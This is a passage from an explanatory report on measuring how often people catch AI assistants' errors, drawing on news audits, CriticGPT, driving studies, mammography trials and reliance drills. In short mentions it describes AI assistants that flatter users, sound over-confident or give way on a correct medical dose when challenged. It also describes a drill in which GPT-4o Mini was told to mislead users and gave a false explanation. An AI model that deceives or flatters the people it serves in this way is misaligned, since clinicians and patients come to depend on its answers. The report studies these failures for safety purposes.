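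$$z(M) = a + b\,\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

The drivers' results allow a rough test. The miss rate was 18.2 percent at 50 percent prevalence and 36.6 percent at 10 percent prevalence. A line through those two points on this scale predicts miss rates of 46 percent at 4 percent prevalence and 61 percent at 1 percent prevalence. The actual rates were 39.7 and 56.9 percent. A straight line through the raw percentages predicts 41 percent at 1 percent prevalence, which is much too low. The data come from two small experiments with different people, so the fairly good match on the first scale could be partly luck.

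The hospital would also be extrapolating a long way. On the logarithmic scale, a 2 percent rate is farther from 10 percent than 10 percent is from 40. The 5 percent group would shorten the gap, but each of its members would see only two errors in 40 drafts. In the Sandia results, detection didn't always change steadily with the model's accuracy. If the hospital's groups didn't fall near a line, the team would have no sound basis for extrapolating.

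Another approach is to show clinicians a long run of correct drafts before introducing an error, much as the test-track drivers had half an hour of good driving before the obstacle. This prevents earlier errors from making clinicians wary, but they can't learn from it how rare errors really are. An assistant with a 5 percent error rate would still produce 49 correct drafts in a row about one time in 12, so clinicians who had seen such a run couldn't tell whether the rate was 5 percent or 2 percent. The team could tell them the rate, but the experiments with tissue samples suggested that a statement about accuracy can change how people respond to errors.

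The team could also recruit more people and show each of them fewer errors. If 240 clinicians each reviewed 50 drafts, one of which contained an error, the error rate would be 2 percent. This would take the same 600 hours and produce the same 240 encounters with errors as giving 30 clinicians 400 drafts each, but it would yield more information because no clinician would contribute several similar results. The confidence interval around a 40 percent miss rate would be 34 to 46 percent, compared with 30 to 50 percent for the 30 clinicians, if we ignore the smaller correlation between people who see the same error.

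If the hospital accepted the wider interval, 100 clinicians would be enough. They would need 250 hours in total, about four times as long as the original study. The error should come at a different point for each person, mostly in the second half, so that most clinicians are used to correct drafts before they reach it. This is the most trustworthy of the three approaches, but it depends on finding 100 clinicians and can't show which of them are habitually careless.

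Researchers might also be able to change the rate people expect without changing the real one. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. In the images whose labels the study needed, 20 percent of the cells were cancerous, and participants received no feedback. The study mixed these with images on which participants did receive feedback, where either 20 or 50 percent of the cells were cancerous. When the share was 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms.

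The hospital could do the reverse by giving feedback only on a set of drafts in which 2 percent are wrong and injecting errors more often into the rest. Clinicians would still notice the errors they caught in the other drafts, so this would only partly hide the higher rate, and the team would have to test whether it worked at all. At the least, the experiment shows that practice drafts need to be designed as carefully as the real ones, because clinicians who get feedback on several errors in practice may start the main task expecting many more.

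With a limited budget, the hospital team could combine two of these approaches. It could keep its 30 clinicians at a 20 percent error rate to learn which kinds of error people miss, and recruit as many others as it can afford to each review 50 drafts, only one of which contains an error. If the second group missed errors far more often, the team would know that the 40 percent figure was too optimistic. With only 30 people in that group, though, the study would have a good chance of detecting the difference only if the miss rate were about 35 percentage points higher.

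## Do injected errors resemble the errors of deployed systems?

Even if the hospital team matched the finished assistant's error rate, its result could be misleading. The clinicians caught 60 percent of the injected errors, but they would catch the same share of the assistant's own errors only if those were about as easy to notice.

### How two errors can differ

The most basic difference between injected errors and those of deployed systems is how obvious they are. If a patient takes 5 milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, most clinicians would notice a draft that lists 500 milligrams, but fewer would notice one that lists 6. A study that mostly injected errors as obvious as 500 milligrams would make clinicians look more watchful than they are.

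An error's seriousness is separate from how easy it is to notice. A draft that omits a severe allergy may look normal, while a misspelt ward name is easy to see and harmless. If many injected errors are trivial, clinicians may notice them but choose not to correct them, and the study will count those choices as over-reliance.

An error may also involve something the user knows less about. A heart specialist is more likely to miss a wrong dose of a psychiatric drug than of a heart drug. Human wizards tend to put errors where they are unsure, but a model may have trouble with different things. It might get a very familiar drug wrong because the record abbreviated the name.

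A deployed system's errors can cluster. If the assistant mixes up two patients with the same surname, every medicine in the draft may be wrong, which gives the clinician several chances to notice. If it mishandles every patient with kidney disease, a clinician who has caught the error once knows where to look next. When experimenters scatter unrelated errors across the drafts, clinicians get neither the repeated chances to notice a mistake nor a pattern to look for.

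Clinicians are also less likely to check a dose written as "warfarin 6 mg" than one written as "warfarin 6 mg (please confirm)". When a clinician questions a wrong dose, one assistant may correct it while another defends it. An assistant may even change a correct dose when questioned, introducing an error that wasn't in the draft.

### How deployed assistants get the news wrong

Journalists have collected detailed data on natural errors. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) describes an audit by 22 media organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the organisations asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added.

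The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers and an issue of any severity in 81 percent. Sourcing caused significant issues most often (31 percent of answers), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent).

A team couldn't use these figures directly as error rates in a study. The 31 percent includes answers that gave no sources, so it isn't a rate of invented citations. The organisations also asked the assistants to use particular broadcasters' material where possible, which most users presumably don't do.

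The mix of errors depended heavily on the product. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. An error repository built from Gemini's answers would have poorly represented the errors Perplexity's users faced, even though both assistants answered the same questions in the same weeks.

The totals also suggest that errors clustered. If significant issues with sourcing, accuracy and context had occurred independently, the share of answers with at least one of them would have been

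$$1 - (0.69 \times 0.80 \times 0.86) \approx 53\%$$

The real share can't have been above 45 percent, because that figure covers significant issues of every kind. So these issues must have occurred together in the same answers more often than chance would produce. Some of this overlap is probably double counting, since a made-up claim attached to a real article is both inaccurate and badly sourced. But some answers did go wrong in several ways. Asked in French about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a newspaper video that contained none of the information.

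Assistants made far more errors on some questions than on others. Excluding sourcing issues, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU and BBC suggest that assistants struggle with fast-moving stories, intricate timelines and detailed information. Readers are likely to be unsure about these too, so the errors may be harder to catch than errors spread evenly over all 30 questions.

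The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts AI assistants' failures into 38 types, including an over-confident tone and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). Some of the examples would be easy to catch. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the source it cited had the correct information.

Other errors are much subtler. ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", when that was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity found no mention of an event on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the event hadn't happened. Someone inventing errors for a study would probably think of changing a number long before attaching a correct number to the wrong region.

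The assistants have changed since mid-2025, so the types of error are probably more useful to a study than the rates. But a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results, as Markowska (2026) describes in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

### What an error repository can hold

An error repository works well for a wrong fact and much less well for an error that depends on what happens around it.

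| Failure | Example | Can an error repository hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated fact | A former pope named as the current one | Yes |
| Invented source | A link to an article that doesn't exist | Yes, if participants can try the link |
| Omission | A missing allergy | Yes, as the same passage without it |
| Over-confident wording | A doubtful dose stated flatly | Yes, with a version for each wording |
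| Several linked errors | Two patients' records mixed up | Only if each entry is a whole draft |
| Recurring pattern | The same mistake for every kidney patient | Only if the team links the entries |
| Giving way when challenged | The assistant abandons a correct dose | No, because the reply depends on the question |
| Misunderstanding the user | A patient leaves out a symptom | No, because the user helps to cause it |
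| Error carried through many actions | Bookings based on a wrong date | No, because later steps depend on earlier ones |

Failures that users help to cause may be common. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. People with a model's help did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. Some of the failures seem to have arisen in the conversation, so a list of the models' wrong answers to complete questions wouldn't include them.

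Agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, raise a further difficulty because one error can affect later steps. Suppose a later version of the hospital's assistant also books follow-up appointments. If it misreads the discharge date, it will count every appointment from the wrong day, and the bookings will still be consistent with each other. Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, will complete 20 steps without an error only about 82 percent of the time.

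To test whether people catch such errors, the team needs a record of the whole run and has to decide what the user can see at each step and when the user can still stop the agent. The team could replay a failed run from a log, but only until the user intervenes. A wizard or a real model then has to take over, because the log doesn't show what the agent would have done after the intervention.

### Bugs that people inserted and bugs that a model made

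At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They tested it on two sets of code with known bugs, one with injected bugs and the other with natural ones.

For the first set, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though they didn't strictly enforce this. For the second set, they used naturally occurring bugs from answers that human raters had already marked down for a clear mistake.

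The inserted bugs were more serious on average than the natural ones, and people found them harder to catch. But the natural set included only bugs that someone had already caught, so the comparison can't show whether natural bugs are easier to catch in general. It therefore can't show whether studies with injected errors underestimate how well people catch errors.

Another result suggests that raters were missing natural errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these reviews agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time.

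The gap exists partly because CriticGPT selected the answers that people reviewed in the first group. It could also have led some reviewers to see problems that didn't exist. Even so, the first raters probably missed many real errors.

Logs from deployed products can have the same gap. User complaints and corrections record only the errors that users caught, so a team that fills its error repository from them will test people on mistakes they are already good at catching.

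Training on inserted bugs also taught the basic version of CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger for inserted bugs than for natural ones. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it kept redesigning its display until clinicians caught every injected dose error, because the new display might draw attention away from errors that the team never injected.

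### Artificial faults in software testing

Software engineers use artificial errors to evaluate a set of automated tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". The engineers count how many of these copies, called mutants, the tests catch.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) compared mutants, which are copies of a program with small injected faults, with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Tests that were better at catching mutants also tended to be better at catching the real faults, even after controlling for how much of the program the tests ran. For 27 percent of the real faults, however, catching the mutants that common tools produce gave little assurance of catching the fault.

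This is encouraging for a team that wants to compare two displays, because artificial errors can rank two sets of tests fairly well without copying every real fault. But the analogy is loose, because a person, unlike an automated test, may get tired, come to expect correct code, or find an artificial error odd. As before, the real faults included only those that somebody had found.

### Estimating how many errors nobody found

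Artificial errors can also help to estimate how many natural ones remain, through a method called error seeding. Suppose that a team adds 20 errors to a set of documents that already contains an unknown number of natural ones. A reviewer finds 15 of the 20 seeded errors and six natural ones. If the reviewer caught natural errors at the same 75 percent rate, the original number of natural errors was

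$$\frac{6}{15/20} = 8,$$

and two are still in the documents.

But natural errors may be harder to find. If $S$ is the number of seeded errors, $s$ the number of those found, and $n$ the number of natural errors found, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n}{r \times s/S},$$

where $r$ is the detection rate for natural errors divided by the detection rate for seeded ones. When $r$ is 1, the total is 8. When natural errors are half as easy to find, $r$ is 0.5, the total is 16, and ten errors remain instead of two. The reviewer's results are the same in both cases, so they can't show which estimate is right.

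Chance adds more uncertainty. Finding 15 of 20 seeded errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 53 to 89 percent, so the total could be roughly 7 to 11 even if $r$ were exactly 1. Seeding more errors would narrow that range but would not help estimate $r$.

The method assumes that injected and natural errors are equally easy to detect, as does any study that applies its detection rate to a real product. The hospital expected 80 of 200 wrong drafts a year to get past its clinicians, assuming that they stayed as careful as they were in the study. If clinicians are only half as likely to catch a natural error as an injected one ($r = 0.5$), they catch 30 percent of the natural errors instead of 60 percent, and 140 wrong drafts get through.

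A team can't estimate $r$ from the OpenAI comparison, because the natural bugs in it were only those that people had caught. The team needs natural errors found by some method other than the kind of review it is testing.

### Do people react differently to different kinds of error?

An unrealistic error can also affect how people treat the rest of a system's output. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people used sunshine, temperature and wind to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants received a hint that made one crop much easier to predict than the other. After a training period in which they saw how accurate an AI was for each crop, they chose whether to use their own predictions or delegate to the AI.

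Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. Others had one that was just as good for the easy crop but made large or frequent errors on the hard one. People delegated the easy crop less often to the second AI. Delegation fell from 46 to 35 percent in one version of the experiment and from 52 to 41 percent in another.

Errors could also increase delegation. When the AI was consistently off by a moderate amount on the easy crop, people delegated the hard crop 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when the AI was good at both.

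At the hospital, errors of one type may therefore affect how clinicians handle another. If the team injects far more dose errors than the real assistant makes, clinicians might also check follow-up appointments more carefully. The study would then overestimate how often clinicians catch wrong appointments when using the real assistant, even if the injected appointment errors were realistic.

Erlei and colleagues also compared an AI that was moderately wrong every time with one that was badly wrong half the time, keeping the average error the same. For the easy crop, they found moderate evidence that people penalised steady errors more than less frequent large ones. But the crops' water needs also varied differently in the two conditions, so the type of AI error may not be the only cause of this difference. Participants couldn't see the AI's prediction before deciding whether to delegate,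 so the experiment measured their willingness to hand over a task rather than their ability to catch a mistake.

People also seem to notice a repeated mistake more readily than scattered ones. In *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto showed people four film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative, with the words that most influenced each decision highlighted. Some participants saw the model treat "recommend" as a sign of a negative review every time, while others saw mistakes in the highlighted words that were unrelated to each other.

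The 289 people in the first experiment were less willing to recommend the system when its mistakes formed a pattern, and more of them gave the highlighted words as a reason. In a second experiment, fewer people chose the more accurate of two systems when its mistakes formed the pattern. Participants were evaluating the systems, so they had more reason to look for faults than ordinary users do. But if a deployed assistant keeps making the same mistake, its users may learn to catch it, and a study that injects unrelated errors would not measure that learning.

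### Making the match closer

The most direct improvement is to replay errors that an earlier model actually made. To avoid collecting only the errors that users noticed, the hospital would have experts check a random sample of drafts against the records. This takes a lot of expert time when errors are rare. At a 2 percent error rate, the experts would need to check about 5,000 drafts to find 100 errors, which would take 500 hours at six minutes per draft.

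Software can find some errors when the right answer is known. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times and used automatic tests to find the failures. They then gave contractors one working and one failing solution to the same problem and asked which was correct. The contractors struggled to answer on the hardest problems, though they had only 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. The hospital could have software compare every dose in thousands of drafts with the record, which would find errors that no clinician had noticed.

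The team can then weight its results by how often each type of error really occurs. Suppose the 240 injected errors were divided equally among three types.

| Type of error | Detection rate in the study | Share of injected errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted medicine | 80% | 33% | 20% |
| Outdated dose | 40% | 33% | 70% |
| Wrong clinic | 60% | 33% | 10% |

The overall detection rate is 60 percent with equal shares and 50 percent with the natural shares ($0.2 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 60$). The team can make this correction without running more sessions. But it assumes that a natural outdated dose is as hard to notice as an injected one, and that changing the mix wouldn't change how people respond to each type. The experiment with the two crops gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

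The team can check the first assumption by reusing the test in which experts sort artificial errors from natural ones, as long as every draft contains an error. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell tampered code from untampered code, which was difficult for small models. But a model could succeed just by spotting the bug, so the test couldn't establish whether inserted bugs looked different from natural ones.

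The sorting test also needs many drafts. Someone who guesses on 100 drafts will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so an expert who sorts 60 percent correctly on average would look like a guesser about half the time. If the experts succeed, the team can ask how they recognized the injected errors and rewrite those errors.

Passing the test doesn't show that injected and natural errors are equally easy to catch, because the experts know that every draft contains an error. To match the two kinds on detectability, the team would mix both into a set of otherwise correct drafts, have clinicians review the drafts as normal work, and compare the share of each kind they catch. It could then replace injected errors that are too easy or too hard to catch, or use the ratio of the two detection rates as an estimate of $r$.

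That estimate would be rough. If the clinicians caught 45 percent of 100 natural errors and 60 percent of 100 injected ones, $r$ would be 0.75, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.98, even if every encounter were independent. Injected errors remain useful even when the team has natural ones to study, because natural errors are scarce and the team can't vary them one feature at a time.

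### Failures that no log contains

A new system may fail in ways that no earlier system did, so even a perfect copy of past errors could test people on the wrong ones. The news audits show how quickly an error log can become outdated. Among the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the later study by the EBU and BBC. The assistants refused to answer 3 percent of the questions in the first study and 0.5 percent in the second, though the second figure covers many more organisations and questions. Within months, an error repository based on the first study would have contained too many refusals.

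Researchers could keep collecting errors from the new model's own drafts until release. This would reveal common failures but could easily miss rare ones. If experts check 1,000 drafts and never see a particular failure, it could still affect up to about 0.3 percent of drafts. At a hospital that produces 10,000 drafts a year, that would be up to about 30 drafts.

The team can also try to learn which properties make an error hard to catch, instead of copying a fixed list of errors. If clinicians usually miss omissions and usually catch contradictions, the team can guess that they will probably miss a new error that involves an omission. To test this approach, the team can predict the detection rate for one known type of error from the results for the others, then run sessions with that type. If the predictions are poor, the team shouldn't trust the approach for errors nobody has seen.

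This reply works only for new errors that appear where the user is looking. If a future assistant writes a flawless summary but sends the patient's record to the wrong clinic, a clinician who checks only the summary can't notice the error, so detection rates measured on drafts would not apply.

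## Do results from simulated systems hold once the real system is in use?

Even if the simulated errors match the real assistant's, the hospital team would have measured clinicians in a study rather than on a ward. How much this matters depends on the team's claim, which might be that one display leads to less over-reliance than another, that clinicians will miss 40 percent of the assistant's errors, or that the assistant is safe to release.

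The claim that one display is better than the other needs the least evidence. The team can randomly assign clinicians to the two displays, and if the study makes both groups equally careful, much of the distortion cancels out. Suppose clinicians in the study miss 40 percent of errors with the old display and 25 percent with the new one. On the ward they might miss 60 and 45 percent, and the new display would still be better. The claim fails only if the new display loses its advantage in ordinary work. For example, a display that makes clinicians open the medicines list before signing could help for two hours but stop helping once they learn to click through it.

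The team can claim that clinicians will miss 40 percent of errors only if the study conditions match the ward in everything that affects detection, or if the team has data from the ward that it can use to correct the figure.

A detection rate alone can't show that the assistant is safe. The hospital expected its clinicians to miss 80 wrong drafts in every 10,000. That is an improvement if clinicians who write their own summaries leave errors in 300 of every 10,000, but not if they leave errors in 30. The team also needs to know how much harm the errors do and whether anyone, such as a pharmacist, catches them later.

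### Simulators, test tracks and roads

Driving researchers say a simulator has relative validity if it shows effects in the right direction, and absolute validity if the effects are also the right size. Relative validity is enough for comparing two displays, but the 40 percent figure needs absolute validity. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, note that driving simulators tend to have only relative validity.

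Their paper reports the roadworks experiment in which all 17 drivers took over when prompted. Each driver steered through a layout of cones on the test track four times: once for practice, once as a manual baseline, once after 4.5 minutes of apparent automation, and once after 14 minutes of it. They played a game on a tablet during the automated stretches.

In earlier simulator experiments, drivers steered later and more sharply after a period of automation than when they had been driving all along. Drivers on the track steered slightly earlier after automation. On average, they began 3.4 seconds before the cones after the short automated period and 3.2 seconds before them after the long one, compared with 3.0 seconds in the manual run. Their peak accelerations after automation were about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as in manual driving, compared with 1.7 times in one simulator experiment and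 two to three times in another, though those experiments measured acceleration somewhat differently.

The steering result therefore differed in direction as well as size, which would count against even relative validity. But the setting may not have caused the difference. In the simulator experiments, the prompt to take over came at the same moment as the obstacle, whereas the drivers on the track got the prompt five to seven seconds before they could see the cones. The track drivers had also practised with the cones, and they knew the layout better by the automated runs because the manual baseline always came first. Pipkorn and colleagues recommend running an identical experiment in both settings, which to their knowledge nobody had done for these aftereffects.

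Eriksson and colleagues, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, compared simulator and road driving more directly. They found that drivers took 1.4 seconds longer on average to resume control in the simulator, a large difference given that the average on the test track was only about three seconds. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, cites studies with hidden drivers in which people responded faster over repeated rides. A single simulator session may therefore make drivers look slower than they would be after some experience on the road.

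However, these results concern how people respond to a prompt, and a user who over-relies on an assistant gets no prompt. Practice could make drivers faster at taking over when prompted while also teaching them that the car rarely needs their help, which would make them less likely to notice a failure that the car didn't announce.

### Misleading advice and breast cancer screening

In medicine, laboratory and clinical results seem to conflict. In the experiment with scripted mammogram ratings, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But AI support worked well in MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast cancer screening.

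Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support.

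The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18). The study met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20 percent or more, but the result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

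Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer (the specificity). Radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The results of the trial and the laboratory experiment are compatible because the experiment measures how well radiologists perform when the AI is wrong, while the trial measures how well screening works overall with an AI that is usually right. The invented figures below show why one result can't be worked out from the other.

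| | Radiologists who rely heavily on the AI | Radiologists who rely on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers the AI flags | 85% | 90% |
| Share of flagged cancers that radiologists find | 90% | 85% |
| Share of unflagged cancers that radiologists find | 30% | 45% |
| Share of all cancers found | 81% | 81% |

Both columns closely match the trial's result, even though radiologists miss 70 percent of the cancers the AI overlooks in the first column and 55 percent in the second. The trial also changed how many radiologists read each examination, so its results reflect more than how they responded to the AI's advice.

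Wrong advice was also far more common in the laboratory, where 12 of the 50 suggestions were false. In the trial's AI group, about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or diagnosed later. If the AI missed 15 percent of those cancers, a radiologist would encounter a missed cancer about once in 800 examinations. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most without cancer (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). They have little chance to learn what the AI's misses look like.

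Some trials can't measure reliance. In ScreenTrustCAD, another study of screening with AI, the software acted as an independent third reader. The two radiologists couldn't see its results, so they couldn't follow its mistakes.

MASAI is much better evidence than a laboratory experiment for deciding whether to use AI in screening. Interval cancers include those that radiologists missed because they trusted the AI, along with every other kind of miss. But a designer who wants radiologists to catch more of the AI's errors can't tell from the trial which errors they miss or why.

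The trial's results also apply most directly to the version of the software it used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were almost the same (44.5 and 45.0 percent). Radiologists might trust the newer version more because it flags nearly every cancer they find themselves, even though it is no better at flagging the ones they miss.

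### Why people may behave differently at work

Most evidence about reliance comes from people who don't do the task for a living. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly laypeople or online crowd workers. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI. In about 45 percent, the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise, and half of the papers listed the use of laypeople or such tasks as a limitation.

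Novices have less knowledge to check advice against, so studies that use them may overstate how often professionals accept errors. But professionals accept errors too, as the radiologists and nurses did. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a car with a hidden driver. The simulated system was a type that lets drivers attend to other things, yet the assessors generally kept watching the traffic, and they took control 43 times without being prompted. Their expertise may explain this, but they also knew that the automation was simulated and had to describe their thoughts aloud to an experimenter, which would encourage anyone to pay attention.

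Low stakes may also make people careless. In the puzzle experiments, participants who received money and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often as those who did not. A clinician has much stronger reasons to catch a wrong dose. But stopping to check on a ward may keep another patient waiting, which is not a concern in a study that has set aside two hours for reviewing drafts.

People who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than usual. They may also assume that the researchers will prevent any harm, as some of the Volvo drivers seem to have done. Which effect is stronger could vary between studies, even if they all conceal the wizard perfectly.

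Habits take longer to form than most studies last, and Raees and Papangelis note that few researchers have examined how reliance develops over time. After six months, one clinician might know that the assistant often uses outdated doses and look for them specifically, while another might have stopped checking after seeing 1,000 correct doses. Two sessions would be too short for either habit to form.

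These differences can raise or lower the result, so the hospital can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin to the 40 percent. It has to measure again after release.

### Has anyone checked a prediction after release?

The most convincing test would use a simulated assistant to predict how often users will catch the real one's errors, then measure how often they do after its release. No published study seems to have done this. The driving experiments compared settings but did not follow a product into use, and MASAI measured patient outcomes without first estimating how many AI errors radiologists would miss.

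A hospital could run such a test after releasing the assistant. Experts would check a random sample of its drafts against the patient records, then see whether each error they found was still in the version the clinician signed. Finding 100 errors would take 500 hours, the same as for an error repository, and would let the hospital estimate the detection rate for natural errors to within about ten percentage points.

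The experts would work on summaries that clinicians had already signed, so the audit needn't affect how anyone reviewed them. But they would have to work quickly, because any error in a signed summary could already be affecting a patient's treatment. The hospital would also need to repeat the audit months later to see how habits had changed.

### Reliance drills

Planting errors in the live system takes less expert time, because the hospital already knows where the errors are. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this regularly. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes an AI system's output worse and observes whether the user follows it. The paper's main example is an assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails.

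The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant. The mistake should be hard enough to notice that catching it is informative, and serious enough that the user would have done better without the AI. For medical emails, any mistake that could harm a patient is serious enough. The organisation can plant the mistake by editing the output by hand or instructing the model to err. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user, and the model gave a false explanation of a heart sound in an exam question that it usually answers correctly.

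The next step is to assess the drill's risks. A drill is most realistic when it interrupts normal work without warning, but then a planted mistake could reach a patient. Hunter and colleagues suggest blocking the doctor from sending any email during the drill and letting doctors suspend drills when something is urgent. In some settings, such as nuclear weapons command, they consider live drills too dangerous under any circumstances and would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

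The assistant then plants a mistake in perhaps one email in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send that email, the system flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant.

Afterwards, the organisation checks whether anyone acted on the mistake and repairs any harm. It also has to watch for indirect effects. Employees who know that their employer might use the system to trick them at any moment may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to unmonitored AI tools. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose and discourage these reactions.

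The last step is to correct over-reliance, starting by telling the doctor that they missed a mistake. Doctors who keep missing mistakes might take a course. If many doctors keep missing them, the organisation may need to change how it reviews the AI's work, or stop using the AI.

A live drill avoids several problems of pre-release studies. The users are professionals doing their normal work, with habits formed over months. Planting one error in a thousand outputs also barely changes the error rate. If 2 percent of the hospital's drafts are already wrong, the drills raise that to about 2.1 percent.

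The low rate makes the results imprecise, though. With 10,000 drafts a year, the hospital would get ten drills. If clinicians missed four of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 70 percent. Planting an error in one in every hundred drafts would narrow the range to about 30 to 50 percent, but it would also raise the total error rate to about 3 percent.

Even then, each of the 30 clinicians would face only about three drills a year, far too few to judge anyone individually. A clinician who catches 90 percent of errors would have a 27 percent chance of missing at least one of the three, while one who catches only half would have a 12.5 percent chance of catching them all. The hospital should therefore use drills to estimate how often the whole group catches errors, and be very cautious about sending individuals on courses based on their results.

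Hunter and colleagues use the stricter definition of over-reliance, which requires that the user would have done better alone. A drill can't establish this by itself. They assume it for the email example because doctors generally give reliable medical information. This assumption is reasonable for a simple dose but less so for a rare disease.

Hunter and colleagues propose a randomised trial to find out whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they report no results. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and the rest would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. Comparing the groups would show whether the drills helped students reject bad advice or just made them distrust all of it. But the trial would test students in a single session, so it couldn't show whether drills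 still work after months on a ward.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have run something close to reliance drills for years. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags. Screeners, the officers who read the images, have to find the fictional threats and then learn whether they were right. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

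Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. They had included extra images that screeners had missed, and after correcting for this, they found that 34 percent looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with a bag or suitcase.

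Screeners at that airport found 88 percent of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this rate overstates how many real threats screeners would find, because unrealistic images are probably easier to spot. They still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, since those who find more fictional threats also do better in a certification test.

Stronger evidence comes from a European airport, where screeners who found more of the planted threat images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This supports using planted images to rank screeners, but it doesn't show that the 88 percent detection rate applies to real threats. The covert tests were also staged. A reasonably reliable score required about 100 planted images per screener. At three drills a year, a hospital clinician would need more than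 30 years to complete that many.

Airports plant threats frequently to counter the prevalence effect. Unlike the planted items in a study before release, these are a permanent part of the job, so screeners always work under the high rate. A hospital that ran frequent drills could use the detection rate from them without correcting for prevalence, as long as it never stopped the drills.

Such a programme is hard to run well. In 2016, GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that incomplete and unreliable test data limited the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA's) ability to evaluate its screening officers. Some airports hadn't reported their results, and officials didn't systematically analyse results for national trends. In a later audit, GAO found that one TSA office chose its covert tests largely by professional judgment rather than risk assessment, so it had little assurance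 that it was testing the most likely threats.

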